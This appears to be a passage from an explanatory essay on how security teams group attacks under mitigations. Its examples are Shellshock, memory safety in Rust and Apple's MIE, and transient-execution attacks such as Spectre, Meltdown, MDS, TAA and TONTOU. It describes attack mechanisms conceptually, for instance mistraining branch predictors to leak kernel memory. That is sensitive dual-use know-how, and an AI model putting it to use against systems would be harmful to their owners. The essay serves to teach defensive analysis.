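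The parser bugs still had to be fixed, because any program that let outsiders choose a suitable environment variable name would expose them again. The Unix-like systems NetBSD and FreeBSD were more cautious and turned off automatic function imports. Wheeler would have preferred bash to use the special names and also import functions only on request, but that could break existing programs. Weimer had found that some people used exported functions, particularly in software for running tests, and even patch 27 broke some programs by tightening the rules for function names.

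The incident also left variants hidden in people's records, because many administrators checked their machines with a short script that tested for only one variant, in which bash ran commands placed after a function. A machine with patch 25 passed, although attackers could still reach the parser. Michal Zalewski proposed a better test, which puts a harmless function in an ordinary variable and asks bash to run it. If bash recognises the function, it is still parsing ordinary variables and the machine needs patch 27. This test covers every variant because they all depend on that parsing.

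CVE IDs were little help here because they identified the six flaws individually and not the change that made them all harmless. Zalewski (2014), in *Re: more bash parser bugs*, told administrators that once they had Weimer's patch there was "no point in obsessing about the status of individual bugs". An administrator who tracked only the IDs could have spent the first week of October worrying about bugs that posed no risk, or closed the first ticket while the parser was still exposed.

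### Memory safety

Shellshock was mostly a mistake in what bash was designed to do. Weimer, in *Re: Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*, pointed out that someone could rewrite the shell in SPARK, a programming language suited to mathematical proof, prove it correct "and still have the bug". The use of uninitialized memory, by contrast, belongs to a large class of flaws that a programming language can prevent.

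A memory-safe program reads and writes only memory that it has allocated and initialized. Buffer overflows break this rule, as do use-after-free bugs, in which a program frees memory but keeps using it after it has been reused for other data. Languages such as C and C++ rely on programmers to avoid these mistakes. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Swift reject many of them before the program runs and insert checks that stop the program if others occur.

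Google has been writing more of Android in Rust for several years. Vander Stoep (2025), writing for Google in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with the 70% usually cited for the industry. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink merely because other flaws became more common.

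Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. The comparison is rough because it rests on a single Rust bug, and people have had much longer to search the older code. But even if Google had found only one in a hundred of the Rust bugs, the true figure would be 20 per million lines, about a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++.

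The second premise is the weak point because Rust protects only code written in it, and Android still contains a lot of C and C++. Even in Rust, programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which allows some operations that the compiler can't check. They need this to control hardware or call code in other languages. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

The one bug was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, and Google fixed it before any public release. It wouldn't have been exploitable on most affected devices, because Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large pieces of memory with guard pages. An overflow that reaches a guard page crashes the program before it can damage anything else. But Google doesn't yet require every manufacturer to use Scudo, so it still assigns CVE IDs to flaws that Scudo would stop.

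Scudo leaves the mistake in the program but makes it harder to exploit. Apple took this approach much further with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which it introduced with the iPhone 17 in 2025. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how MIE combines memory allocators that keep different types of data apart with hardware checks on memory access. The allocator gives each piece of memory a secret tag, and the processor allows only requests that carry the same tag. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so an overflow into the next piece fails. The allocator also changes the tag when it reuses a piece of memory, so any attempt to use the old contents fails too.

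The tags build on a 2019 design by Arm, whose processor designs Apple's chips are based on. Apple rejected the original version for reasons that show how the second and third premises can fail. The hardware didn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could aim an overflow there instead. In one mode, the processor also reported a bad access only after it happened, which left the attacker a short time to act. Apple worked with Arm on a revised design that makes untagged memory harder to reach, and Apple uses only the mode that checks each access immediately. The scheme also depends on attackers not learning the tags. Researchers have extracted tags on Google's Pixel phones by exploiting the processor's transient execution. Apple says it designed its chips so that tags can't leak this way.

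The first premise doesn't hold for every memory-safety flaw. A program can overflow one part of an allocation into another part of the same allocation, and because both parts have the same tag, the hardware doesn't detect the overflow. Apple acknowledges that MIE doesn't stop such flaws but calls them extremely rare.

Apple tested MIE by trying to rebuild sophisticated attacks that others had used against its devices, and it presents six of these attacks in a chart. Its researchers replaced the broken parts with newer vulnerabilities that seemed likely to survive MIE, but couldn't get any of the attacks to work. This is better evidence than rerunning old attacks would be, since the researchers knew the defence and were trying to get around it. However, Apple was testing its own product, and only against the vulnerabilities its researchers thought of trying.

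In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced that its researchers, with help from the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, had built a working attack on the kernel of a Mac with MIE enabled. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published in July after Apple fixed the flaws, identifies them as a type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of object as another, and a leak of uninitialized memory. Either can occur without an overflow or the use of freed memory. Rust would normally prevent both outside `unsafe` blocks.

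Calif's attack is consistent with Apple's main claim that MIE makes attacks much more expensive. Apple admits no security is perfect, and it aimed MIE chiefly at spyware on iPhones, whereas Calif's attack starts from an ordinary user account on a Mac. But Calif had a working attack within a week of finding the flaws. Anyone who had recorded memory corruption as covered by MIE would have overlooked this variant.

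### Ranking mitigations

These cases suggest an order based on how strong a reason each kind of mitigation gives for grouping attacks under it.

| What the mitigation does | Examples | Why it might stop unknown variants | How a variant gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the cause | Parameterized queries; Rust outside `unsafe` blocks; bash without automatic function imports | The program can no longer make the mistake | Some of the code still works the old way |
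| Blocks a necessary step | Weimer's naming rule; guard pages; memory tags | The mistake remains, but attackers can't reach or use it | The attacker finds a way around the barrier, or a variant doesn't need the step |
| Detects known patterns | Deleting `../`; lists of forbidden commands | It might happen to match them | The attacker writes the same attack differently |

Removing the cause ranks above blocking a step because it leaves nothing for a later change to expose. The distinction isn't always sharp. Weimer's rule stopped Bash from parsing ordinary variables, which could count as removing the cause of Shellshock, but it only blocked access to the bugs in the parser. Zalewski described it as a shield for the parser that did not eliminate the problems. Whether the rule removed the cause or blocked a step depends on which class the team has in mind.

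Pattern detection gives the weakest support because nothing ties the pattern to what makes the attack work. Wheeler's history describes how Apache Struts, a framework for building websites, treated parts of web requests as executable expressions. Its developers blocked specific attacks as they learned of them, which a critic compared to whack-a-mole. OWASP's advice on SQL injection follows much the same order as the table, with prepared statements first and escaping last, as "strongly discouraged".

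A mitigation that gives a stronger reason for grouping doesn't necessarily stop more attacks. Rust gives a stronger reason than Scudo does, but Scudo protects Android's older C and C++ code, which may take many years to replace. A team with a lot of old code may get more protection in the short term from a mitigation applied to all of it than from rewriting a small part, though applying that mitigation doesn't prove that the whole class is covered.

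The kind of tool doesn't settle the rank either. Suppose a company had responded to Shellshock with a firewall rule that rejected any web request containing `() {`. This looks like pattern detection, but it would have blocked a necessary step for every attack that arrived through the website, including ones that exploited undiscovered parser bugs. Bash ignored any variable that didn't begin with those characters, so every variant needed them. The rule would not have stopped attacks that reached bash by other routes, such as remote logins or a malicious server that hands out internet addresses on the local network.

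## How the choice of category hid processor attacks

Every Shellshock attack relied on a variable that began with the same few characters, so there was an obvious step to define the class by. In a transient execution attack, the attacker has to start the transient execution, access a secret while it lasts, and send the secret out through the cache or another side channel. A team can group these attacks by any of those steps, but it will tend to overlook variants that differ in a step it left out.

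At first, researchers and manufacturers numbered the attacks, with names such as Variant 2 and Variant 3a. Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss (2020), in *The Evolution of Transient-Execution Attacks*, recall that people expected more Spectre variants but thought Meltdown was a one-off. Foreshadow, also disclosed in 2018, showed otherwise by using a different fault to read secrets from the cache. The numbers could also mislead. An attack that lets a program transiently overwrite read-only memory was named "Spectre Variant 1.2", although it begins with a fault and involves no wrong prediction. Someone who trusted that name would have turned to defences that control prediction, which can't stop the attack.

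### A tree of attacks

Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, replaced the numbers with a tree. The tree first splits attacks by what starts the transient execution, which is a wrong prediction by the processor in Spectre attacks and an instruction that causes a fault in Meltdown attacks. A fault is an error that the operating system can correct before letting the program continue. The tree deliberately leaves out how the attacker extracts the secret.

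The split matters because the two kinds of attack need different defences. Defences against Spectre concern the predictors and the victim's code. Meltdown does not rely on the victim's code, but hardware designers can stop it by substituting a dummy value for the forbidden data. *Evolution of Defenses against Transient-Execution Attacks* (Canella, Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues, 2020) reports that newer Intel processors return zero when a program tries to read kernel memory.

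The Spectre side of the tree is divided by predictor. The first predicts whether a conditional branch will jump (Spectre-PHT, after the pattern history table), the second where a branch will lead (Spectre-BTB, after the branch target buffer), and the third where a function will return to (Spectre-RSB, after the return stack buffer). The fourth predicts whether a read from memory depends on an earlier, unfinished write (Spectre-STL, for "store to load").

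For the first three, the attacker has to mistrain the predictor by running branches that cause it to make wrong predictions. The attacker can do this inside the victim program or from a separate program. In either case, the attacker can use the address of the victim's branch or a different address that the predictor treats as the same, because some predictors use only part of an address. That makes four methods for each predictor. The table shows which ones other researchers had already demonstrated on Intel processors and which were new.

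| Where the training happens | Spectre-PHT | Spectre-BTB | Spectre-RSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim program, same address | known | new | known |
| Victim program, confusable address | new | known | known |
| Separate program, same address | new | known | known |
| Separate program, confusable address | new | known | known |

The Meltdown side sorts attacks by the type of fault. Page faults, which occur when a program uses memory in a way its memory map forbids, are divided further by the permission involved. The original Meltdown attack bypasses the mark that reserves memory for the kernel, Foreshadow exploits entries marked "not present", and the misnamed Variant 1.2 bypasses the read-only mark.

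### Six overlooked attacks

The four cells marked "new" hold four of the six attacks that Canella and colleagues found by filling in the tree. The three in the Spectre-PHT column worked on processors from Intel, AMD and ARM. They matter when an attacker can't run the victim's code at will. Intel's SGX feature, for example, lets a program keep secrets in an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system can't read. Some enclaves run only once, so an attacker can't train the predictor by running them repeatedly. With a confusable address, the attacker can do all the training outside the enclave.

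In the new Spectre-BTB attack, the victim mistrains the predictor by running its own branch with valid inputs. This may get around defences that clear or isolate the predictor before the victim starts, because the mistraining happens within the victim. But the attack is weaker than the usual kind because the attacker can't send the victim to an arbitrary destination.

The other two attacks came from faults that nobody had tested thoroughly. One bypasses protection keys, which let a program block access to parts of its own memory without calling the kernel. On a rented Amazon server, the researchers used a key to block reading and writing of data, but still recovered it during transient execution. The other attack exploits instructions that check whether a position lies inside an array and cause a fault if it doesn't. Data beyond the end of the array leaked before the fault took effect.

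Earlier researchers had noticed the second problem with Intel's newer bounds-checking instructions but classified it as a Spectre attack. Canella and colleagues argued that the attack involved no prediction, citing measurements in which the instructions put no load on the branch predictor. Their version of the attack for an older instruction also worked on AMD processors, which many people had assumed were immune to Meltdown-type attacks.

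Some gaps in the tree led to no attack. Division by zero produced only zeros, and the researchers saw no leaks from misaligned reads, reads past the limit of a memory segment or attempts to run forbidden code. Still, they warned that their experiments might simply have failed, and by 2020, according to Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss, another team had found an attack that bypassed segment limits on AMD processors. The tree was good for choosing what to test, but a failed test was weak evidence that no attack existed.

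### How the deployed defences fared

Canella and colleagues also tried Meltdown-type attacks on fully patched machines. The original attack failed on a recent Intel Whiskey Lake processor even after they turned off the operating system's protection, which supported Intel's claim to have fixed that flaw in hardware. But the read-only and bounds-check attacks worked on that processor and on two older Intel models. A bounds-check attack also worked on an AMD processor, and the protection-key attack worked on the Amazon server.

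All the surviving attacks stay within one level of privilege. The patches stopped a user program from reading the kernel's memory but not from crossing barriers inside itself. This gap is serious for software such as a web browser, which may run a stranger's code in the same process as private data. If a browser relied on those barriers, a maker who had recorded "Meltdown: patched" would have missed several variants that still worked.

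Another approach was to prevent the fault, which worked only if the attacker had no other way to cause one. Operating systems used to delay switching the floating-point registers between programs. A program that used them before the switch caused a fault and could transiently read the previous program's values. Linux now switches them immediately, so using them never causes that fault. SGX seemed to have similar protection because reading an enclave from outside returned a dummy value instead of causing a fault. Foreshadow got around this by marking the enclave's memory as "not present", so that reading it caused a different fault and exposed the data.

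The results for Spectre were also mixed. Some defences block only one side channel. Browser makers, for example, made their clocks less precise so that attackers couldn't time memory reads, but researchers found other ways to build a timer. Barrier instructions are meant to delay later instructions until the processor has resolved a branch. Canella and colleagues still leaked data past certain barriers on Intel and ARM processors by using the TLB, a small store of recent address translations. They saw no leaks with two other techniques but couldn't rule them out.

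Putting a barrier at every branch slowed one benchmark by 62 to 75 percent, so Linux developers instead looked for individual pieces of code that an attacker could exploit. In April 2018, their scanning tool listed 736 candidates, many of them false alarms, and they had hardened about 15 places. They steadily hardened more, but by kernel version 5.0 they had undone the change in 13 of them. Canella and colleagues took this as a sign of confusion about what needed fixing.

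### What the tree has gained

These tests cover the processors and patches of 2018 and 2019, and the tree has grown since. Researchers soon found that a Meltdown-type attack could start with an "assist" instead of a fault. In an assist, the processor runs a short internal routine to finish a difficult operation, and data can leak while it runs. The names in the tree came to record whether an attack used a fault or an assist, and which internal buffer the data leaked from.

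In 2020 a team that included five of the researchers who built the tree published Load Value Injection (LVI), which reverses the direction of Meltdown's data flow. The attacker makes a read in the victim program fault or need an assist, and the processor transiently gives the victim a value that the attacker planted. LVI has the same trigger as Meltdown but happens in the victim program, like Spectre. Because the tree's first split was based only on the trigger, it did not show that this combination was missing.

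Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss therefore sorted Meltdown-type attacks into three groups by what the processor does wrong. In the first, which includes the original Meltdown, the processor fetches the requested data but checks permission too late. In the second, which includes Foreshadow, it treats meaningless information as a valid address. In the third, it returns stale data left by an earlier operation. This grouping makes it clearer which attacks a defence can stop. Taking kernel memory out of a program's memory map removes the data that the original Meltdown reads, but it doesn't remove stale data from a buffer.

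The Spectre side of the tree has also grown. *Phantom Trails* (2025) describes a tool that automatically tests processor designs and found an attack on a loop predictor in BOOM, an open processor design. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, had already judged that Meltdown-type flaws, unlike Spectre, had "proven to be tractable". It took several years of repairs to reach that point, and some of the most awkward repairs were for attacks on buffers.

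### Leaks from internal buffers

A processor keeps data in small buffers while moving it between memory, the cache and the registers. On 14 May 2019, Intel and several research teams disclosed that many Intel processors could leak this data. Intel called the problem Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) and assigned it four CVE IDs.

| Intel's name | CVE ID | Where the data leaks from |
|---|---|---|
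| MSBDS | CVE-2018-12126 | Store buffers, which hold values on their way to memory |
| MFBDS | CVE-2018-12130 | Fill buffers, which hold data moving in or out of the nearest cache |
| MLPDS | CVE-2018-12127 | Load ports, which deliver values that a program reads |
| MDSUM | CVE-2019-11091 | Buffers holding data from memory that the processor never caches |

*MDS* (2019), a website by the VUSec security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, explains how the group's RIDL attack works. The attacking program attempts a read that the processor can't complete immediately, for instance because it causes a page fault. The processor briefly supplies whatever data is in one of its buffers, and that data may belong to another program, the kernel or another customer's virtual machine. Transient instructions then record the value in the cache, as in a Meltdown attack.

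The attacker can't choose which address to read and has to wait for useful data to pass through the buffer. VUSec solved this by repeatedly trying to log in, which made the system keep reading its password file. The first version of the attack took 24 hours to recover the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which the system stores a password.

Existing defences protected particular addresses or the cache, so they didn't stop these attacks, which used neither as their source. According to VUSec's website, Intel's hardware fixes for Meltdown made recent processors more vulnerable than older ones to Fallout, another team's attack on the store buffers.

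The 2019 tree had no level for these buffers, although it showed whether an attack could reach memory, the cache or registers. Researchers at Graz University of Technology who worked on the tree had sent Intel a working example in March 2018 and traced it to the fill buffer by May, but the details stayed under embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret while manufacturers prepare fixes. Other researchers who used the tree to look for gaps had less information.

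Intel's categories added to the secrecy. At least five other teams reported related leaks between June 2018 and January 2019, and Intel filed them under different buffers. VUSec complained that these fine distinctions and the embargoes kept people who had found closely related flaws from learning about each other until very late.

### Why one instruction seemed enough

The remedy was much simpler than the list of flaws. It reused VERW, an old instruction that checks whether a program may write to a segment of memory. Intel's microcode update made VERW also overwrite the affected buffers. The operating system runs it just before handing the processor to a user program or virtual machine, which should then be unable to read data left in those buffers.

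The argument for relying on VERW is similar to those in the earlier examples. Every MDS attack needs someone else's data to be in a buffer when the attacker reads from it, so clearing the buffers with VERW prevents the attack whichever fault the attacker uses. Four CVE IDs could therefore share one mitigation. The Linux kernel documentation also describes MDS as a single family of attacks on "internal buffers in Intel CPUs".

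VERW had one well-known limit. Hyperthreading, a feature of many Intel processors, lets two programs share a core at the same time. The victim can then refill the buffers while the attacker is running, so clearing them between programs isn't enough. VUSec recommended turning hyperthreading off. Leaving it on was a known risk, but the next three problems affected people who thought they had followed the instructions.

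### Processors listed as free of MDS

Newer Intel processors set a flag called MDS_NO to indicate that they don't have the MDS flaws. An operating system that finds the flag set can skip the VERW step. In November 2019, VUSec and Intel disclosed that many of these processors still leaked from the same buffers.

The attack uses Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), which let a program group memory operations so that either all of them take effect or none do. If something interferes, the processor aborts the group and undoes its work. While the abort is pending, an unfinished read inside the group can pick up leftover data from a buffer. In *Addendum 1 to RIDL*, van Schaik, Milburn and colleagues (2019) caused aborts by removing some data from the cache and then reading it inside a group. Intel named the flaw TSX Asynchronous Abort (TAA). TAA also made the password attack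 much faster, cutting its time to 30 seconds and later to 4.

Intel (2019) explained that TAA "affects the same buffers" as MDS but received its own CVE ID because it used a new mechanism. The existing MDS mitigation also covered TAA on processors with the MDS flaws. But if a processor had MDS_NO and TSX, the system owner had to either start running VERW, in some cases with new microcode to make it effective, or turn TSX off. An owner who had replaced an old processor with a supposedly safer one might therefore have lost protection against TAA.

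MDS_NO was accurate if "MDS" meant the mechanisms Intel had listed under that name. The mistake was using it to decide whether the buffers needed clearing. In the notation used earlier, TAA belonged to B(m) wherever the operating system ran a working VERW, but systems did not deploy m when the flag was set. A flag meaning "no transient read can reach these buffers" would have justified skipping the clearing, though Intel would have had to examine every possible trigger before setting it.

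Turning off TSX, one of the two remedies for TAA, stops every attack that depends on TSX and has little downside where no program uses the feature. Clearing the buffers, the other remedy, could also stop an attack with a trigger nobody has found yet, as long as the attacker still needs leftover data.

### A cleaning step that left data behind

On some older processors, the operating system did run VERW, but the first microcode update overwrote the buffers with stale data, which could itself be sensitive. Van Schaik and colleagues saw this on several processors, including the desktop i7-7700K. An attacker could still read secrets across privilege boundaries with hyperthreading turned off. Intel told them that the bug affected only its Skylake processors for personal computers.

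Grouping these attacks was sensible, but the mitigation covered less than its label suggested. Intel had also published longer sequences of ordinary instructions that cleared the buffers without the microcode update. These were much slower but appeared to work correctly, so the fault lay in the new version of VERW, not in the idea of clearing the buffers. An administrator who checked only that the system ran VERW would have missed the fault. ZombieLoad, which describes another attack on the fill buffers, also showed that the first update didn't fully work.

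### Other ways into the buffers

Intel released new microcode in November 2019, but VUSec could still extract data. *Addendum 2 to RIDL* (van Schaik, Milburn and colleagues, 2020) described two remaining attacks the following January. Both moved data into buffers that RIDL could already read.

The first, L1D Eviction Sampling, exploits the nearest cache. VERW empties the fill buffers but doesn't clear the cache. When the processor later removes data from that cache to make room, the data passes through a fill buffer, where the attacker can read it. This breaks the third premise of the argument for a shared mitigation, because the eviction restores the necessary step after the mitigation has acted. VUSec had warned in a draft of its original paper that a proper fix would also flush the whole cache at every switch between programs, but removed that sentence before publication because Intel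 hadn't yet fixed the problem.

Intel said the attack had little or no effect on virtual machines where the operator had already installed the Foreshadow mitigations, which include flushing that cache. The fix for one named flaw therefore also protected against a variant of another, which an operator who matched patches to CVE IDs one by one would have had no reason to expect.

The second attack, Vector Register Sampling, recovers values from vector registers, which processors use to calculate with several numbers at once. It can recover these values even if the program never stored them in memory. VUSec produced the attack by changing one line in an example it had sent Intel in May 2019. That example relied on misaligned memory access, a fault that Canella and colleagues had tested without seeing a leak. Their tests had shown that the value at the misaligned address didn't reach the transient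 instructions. VUSec used the same type of fault to obtain leftover data from elsewhere, so both results can be correct.

The researchers weren't impressed by their new attacks, which they called "more RIDL". Intel treated them as two vulnerabilities with separate CVE IDs. Each description was reasonable for its purpose, but the researchers' was more useful for deciding what an engineer should check next, namely every other path by which data could enter a buffer.

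### Two accounts of what went wrong

VUSec says it sent Intel several working examples on 29 September 2018, including one for TAA. Intel paid a bounty but asked no technical questions. On 10 May 2019, four days before the public announcement, VUSec obtained Intel's full plan, tested the microcode and found that it didn't stop everything in the September submission. Intel asked VUSec to keep the remaining problems secret until November. In July, Intel told VUSec that Intel's security response team had missed the September examples.

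VUSec blamed a lost submission, but it also accused Intel of fixing individual examples without looking for the underlying cause, so that small changes to an example led to a new name and a new embargo. Both addenda call such "spot" mitigations questionable. The group said it had spent months trying to persuade Intel that the cache and register leaks needed attention.

Intel (2020) gave a milder account when it announced the two remaining flaws. Jerry Bryant, a communications director in its security group, wrote that Intel had confirmed in November that some data might still leak and had promised further microcode. He said the updates since May 2019 had "cumulatively and substantially reduced the overall attack surface". Intel published the announcement before its fixes were ready, which Bryant presented as a commitment to transparency. It knew of no attacks outside laboratories, and by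 19 February it had sent the microcode to computer manufacturers. Bryant didn't discuss the missed examples or the charge that Intel worked one variant at a time.

His claim of steady progress is compatible with most of VUSec's complaints. Each update may have closed some leaks, and Intel was right that clearing buffers for MDS also helped against TAA on many machines. The disagreement is over whether Intel should have dealt with the remaining paths together. Lost performance may have been one reason to hesitate. In Intel's own measurements on a standard set of benchmarks, the effect of the Foreshadow mitigations ranged from a slight speed-up to a 31 percent slowdown.

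Intel missed the September files through an administrative error, which better handling of reports could have prevented however Intel classified attacks. The error helps explain why Intel had no public fix for TAA in May 2019. But the ZombieLoad team also reported TAA in April 2019, so Intel had a second chance before the announcement. VUSec had been pressing Intel about cache evictions since January, when it first shared its draft paper. If VUSec's account is right, Intel knew about that leak for months and disagreed about whether it needed a fix.

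The classification error was to assume that a processor free of the listed MDS mechanisms couldn't leak data through the MDS buffers. Reading the September files might have exposed this error sooner, but losing them didn't cause it. The stale data in VERW had a third cause, a microcode bug, which neither careful filing nor better categories would have fixed.

### Clearing buffers again

Engineers kept clearing buffers as a mitigation despite its poor start. The Linux kernel documentation's *Processor MMIO Stale Data Vulnerabilities* covers flaws in how some Intel processors handle memory-mapped input and output, in which programs control devices by reading and writing special addresses. These flaws can move stale data into the fill buffers, where a transient execution attack may then read it, but they aren't transient execution attacks themselves. Some of the mitigations resemble those for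 MDS, which makes sense if the class consists of ways to steal data from those buffers but would be hard to guess from the trigger.

Linux also uses VERW against Register File Data Sampling, a flaw that exposes values other software previously held in registers. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the flaw affects only Intel's Atom processors and the related efficiency cores. VERW did not clear these values until Intel extended it with a microcode update.

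AMD adopted the same approach in July 2025 for four flaws it called Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA). The Hacker News' *AMD Warns of New Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) reported that AMD found them after reviewing a study by Microsoft and ETH Zurich. The attacker infers other programs' data from small differences in how long instructions take. Tenable's *CVE-2024-36357* describes one flaw that can reveal data from the cache nearest the processor core. The affected products include AMD's Zen 3 and Zen 4 server processors.

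On these processors, new microcode allows VERW to clear the relevant state, and the operating system again runs it before handing over control. Linux already did this for Intel processors, so developers could extend that defence to AMD's flaw. But AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) requires both the microcode and the software update, and a machine with only the software update may run VERW without clearing what TSA exposes.

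Reusing VERW let AMD and Linux developers adopt an established method quickly. That doesn't show that it stops every TSA variant, and AMD claims only that the updates "help mitigate" the attacks. After Intel's experience with VERW, outside tests on patched machines would be better evidence of protection than the presence of the instruction. Frequent clearing can also slow a computer, so AMD advised administrators to consider whether their systems needed it, as TechSpot's *AMD warns of new Meltdown, Spectre-style flaws in desktop and server CPUs* noted.

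In a newer case, AMD grouped an attack under advice instead of an update. In August 2026, AMD (2026) responded to a report that programs on all Zen processors could leak information by competing for the scheduler, the part that decides when instructions run. AMD called this a variant of known techniques, not a new vulnerability, and said its existing recommendations still applied. These include constant-time algorithms, which keep secrets from affecting how long a program takes. AMD's decision may be correct for software that follows the advice, but computer owners have no single patch to install and no easy way to tell which programs are covered.

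## Spectre variant 2 and defences that share an assumption

VERW clears data that one program has left in a processor's buffers before another program can read it. Processors also carry predictions over from one program to the next, which Spectre variant 2 exploits. An attacker trains the processor to mispredict where the kernel will jump, and the kernel then leaks its own memory. Since 2018, chip makers and operating system developers have added defences that clear the predictors or keep different programs' training apart. Researchers broke several of these defences one at a time. In 2026, two researchers at MIT pointed out that most of them rest on the same assumption.

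### How a prediction leaks kernel memory

The kernel uses indirect branches constantly. When a program reads a file, for example, the kernel looks up the address of the right function for that kind of file and jumps to it. The processor predicts that address from the branch target buffer, a table of recent destinations. *Branch History Injection* (Barberis, Frigo and colleagues, 2022) explains that the processor finds the right entry with a tag computed from the branch's own address and the **branch history**, a compressed record of the branches that ran just before it. The history improves the prediction because a branch's destination often depends on what the program has just done.

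On a processor without defences, an attacker's program can run a branch with the same tag as a kernel branch and train the branch predictor to expect a jump to an address the attacker has chosen. The attacker then makes a system call. When the kernel reaches its branch, the processor finds the attacker's entry in the predictor and transiently runs the code at that address.

The attacker picks a **disclosure gadget**, a piece of existing kernel code that reads a value and then accesses memory at an address that depends on that value. The attacker then recovers the value from the cache, as in other Spectre attacks. An attacker can mistrain an indirect branch to lead almost anywhere in the kernel, whereas a conditional branch has only two possible paths.

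### Retpoline, eIBRS and Safe RET

Retpoline is a software technique that keeps the processor from using the branch target buffer for indirect branches. The compiler replaces each of these branches with a call followed by a return, the instruction that normally takes a program back to where it called the current function. The processor predicts a return's destination from the return stack buffer, which gains an address with each call. The added call puts the address of a harmless endless loop in that buffer, so the processor waits in the loop until it determines the real destination.

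Retpoline gives up the speed that indirect prediction provides, so Intel built a hardware alternative called eIBRS (Enhanced Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation). It keeps the destinations that user programs train separate from those the kernel uses. The older IBRS required the operating system to write to a control register on every kernel entry, but eIBRS needs this only once, at startup. Arm and AMD added similar features to their newer chips. Barberis and colleagues found that Linux, Windows and two common systems for running virtual machines all relied on hardware isolation where the processor offered it.

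**Safe RET** is a Linux defence for returns on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. The kernel sends every return through one short sequence of instructions. The sequence first makes a call, which puts a safe address on top of the return stack buffer, so the return that follows doesn't use anything an attacker put in the buffer earlier. On each entry to the kernel, Linux also clears any predictions an attacker may have planted for the sequence's own instructions.

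### Assumptions that failed one at a time

The effectiveness of each defence depends on how accurate its designers' assumptions about the processor were. The table lists the assumptions that researchers disproved between 2022 and 2025.

| Defence | Assumption | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | The processor won't predict a return as if it were an indirect branch | Retbleed (2022) |
| eIBRS | Isolating the destinations of branches is enough | Branch History Injection (2022) |
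| jmp2ret, AMD's answer to Retbleed | Nothing corrupts return predictions once the kernel is running | Inception (2023) |
| IBPB, a command that erases indirect predictions | It erases all of them | Incomplete barrier on two Intel designs (2024) |
| Clearing or isolating branch history | Harmful training has to come from outside the kernel | Training Solo (2025) |
| eIBRS again | A user program's training can't end up among the kernel's predictions | Branch Privilege Injection (2025) |

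In *RETBLEED*, Wikner and Razavi leaked kernel memory from fully patched Intel and AMD machines. On Intel, returns became vulnerable when the return stack buffer ran out of addresses. On AMD, an attacker could plant an entry for the return in the branch target buffer. SecurityWeek reported their complaint that retpoline did not account for returns as a means of attack. AMD responded with jmp2ret, which sends the kernel's returns through one central location and clears that location's prediction on each kernel entry. Intel went back to IBRS on vulnerable systems.

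Branch History Injection (BHI) exploited a gap in eIBRS. Intel had isolated the predicted branch destinations but not the branch history, so a user program could shape the history before the kernel started running and influence which of the kernel's own predictor entries the processor picked. Barberis and colleagues read kernel memory this way at 160 bytes per second. They recommended going back to retpoline even on the latest machines. Retpoline was a sensible answer to BHI, but an administrator who relied on it to stop every form of variant 2 would again have been making a false assumption, because Retbleed broke retpoline the same year.

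BHI does not require the attacker to load a program into the kernel. People first thought it was impractical unless ordinary users could do so through a Linux feature called eBPF, which Linux distributions then turned off for those users by default. A later attack called InSpectre Gadget used only code that was already in the kernel. Intel then recommended clearing the branch history on every entry to the kernel, using a loop of ordinary branches on older processors. Newer processors have a hardware control, BHI_DIS_S, that isolates the branch history, and the latest do this automatically under the name BHI_NO.

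Inception was an attack on AMD processors, which sometimes predict a branch or a call at a place where the program has neither. An attacker could plant such predictions to make the processor add false addresses to the return stack buffer while the kernel was running. Jmp2ret cleared predictor state on entry to the kernel, which was too early to stop the attack. AMD replaced it with Safe RET.

The 2024 failure was simpler. IBPB (Indirect Branch Prediction Barrier) is a command that should stop predictions stored before it runs from influencing later indirect branches. Wikner (2024) found in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* that faulty microcode in Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove designs left some return predictions in place, and Wikner used them to attack one program from another. As with the first microcode update for VERW, the mitigation covered less than its name implied.

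Both 2025 attacks got past the isolation between user programs and the kernel. In Training Solo, one part of the kernel trains the predictions that another part uses, so the training doesn't have to cross the boundary. Some of the Training Solo attacks used classic BPF, the predecessor of eBPF. Barberis and colleagues had already built a kernel-to-kernel attack in 2022 and warned that isolating branch history as well wouldn't be enough. Branch Privilege Injection exploited a delay in Intel processors' predictor updates, which let a user program train the kernel's predictions despite eIBRS.

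### The assumption that the defences share

*TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) classifies most of these defences as neutralization, which means removing the influence of whatever a predictor has learned so far, by either clearing or isolating it. The paper calls it **entry neutralization** when this happens once, as the kernel starts running. Examples are eIBRS, jmp2ret and the clearing of branch history. Retpoline and Safe RET use **in-place neutralization**, which happens immediately before each protected branch.

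In both cases, the processor neutralizes the predictor at time t₁ and uses it at a later time, t₂. The defence needs the predictor to be free of the attacker's influence at t₂, but only ensures this at t₁. It therefore assumes that nothing hostile disturbs the predictor in between, which is the premise that a removed step stays removed until use.

Trujillo and Yan gave the name TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use", to attacks that exploit the gap. The name comes from time of check to time of use, a familiar kind of software flaw. On the profile site, for example, an attacker who could write to the folder might wait until the program approved a harmless file, then swap it for a link to `keys.txt` before the program opened it.

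Developers had reasons to believe that the predictor would stay neutralized until the protected branch ran. In Safe RET, only two fixed instructions run between the two steps, and it is easy to see that neither trains a predictor. This is harder to check for entry neutralization, because the kernel may run a lot of code before it reaches the branch that needs protection.

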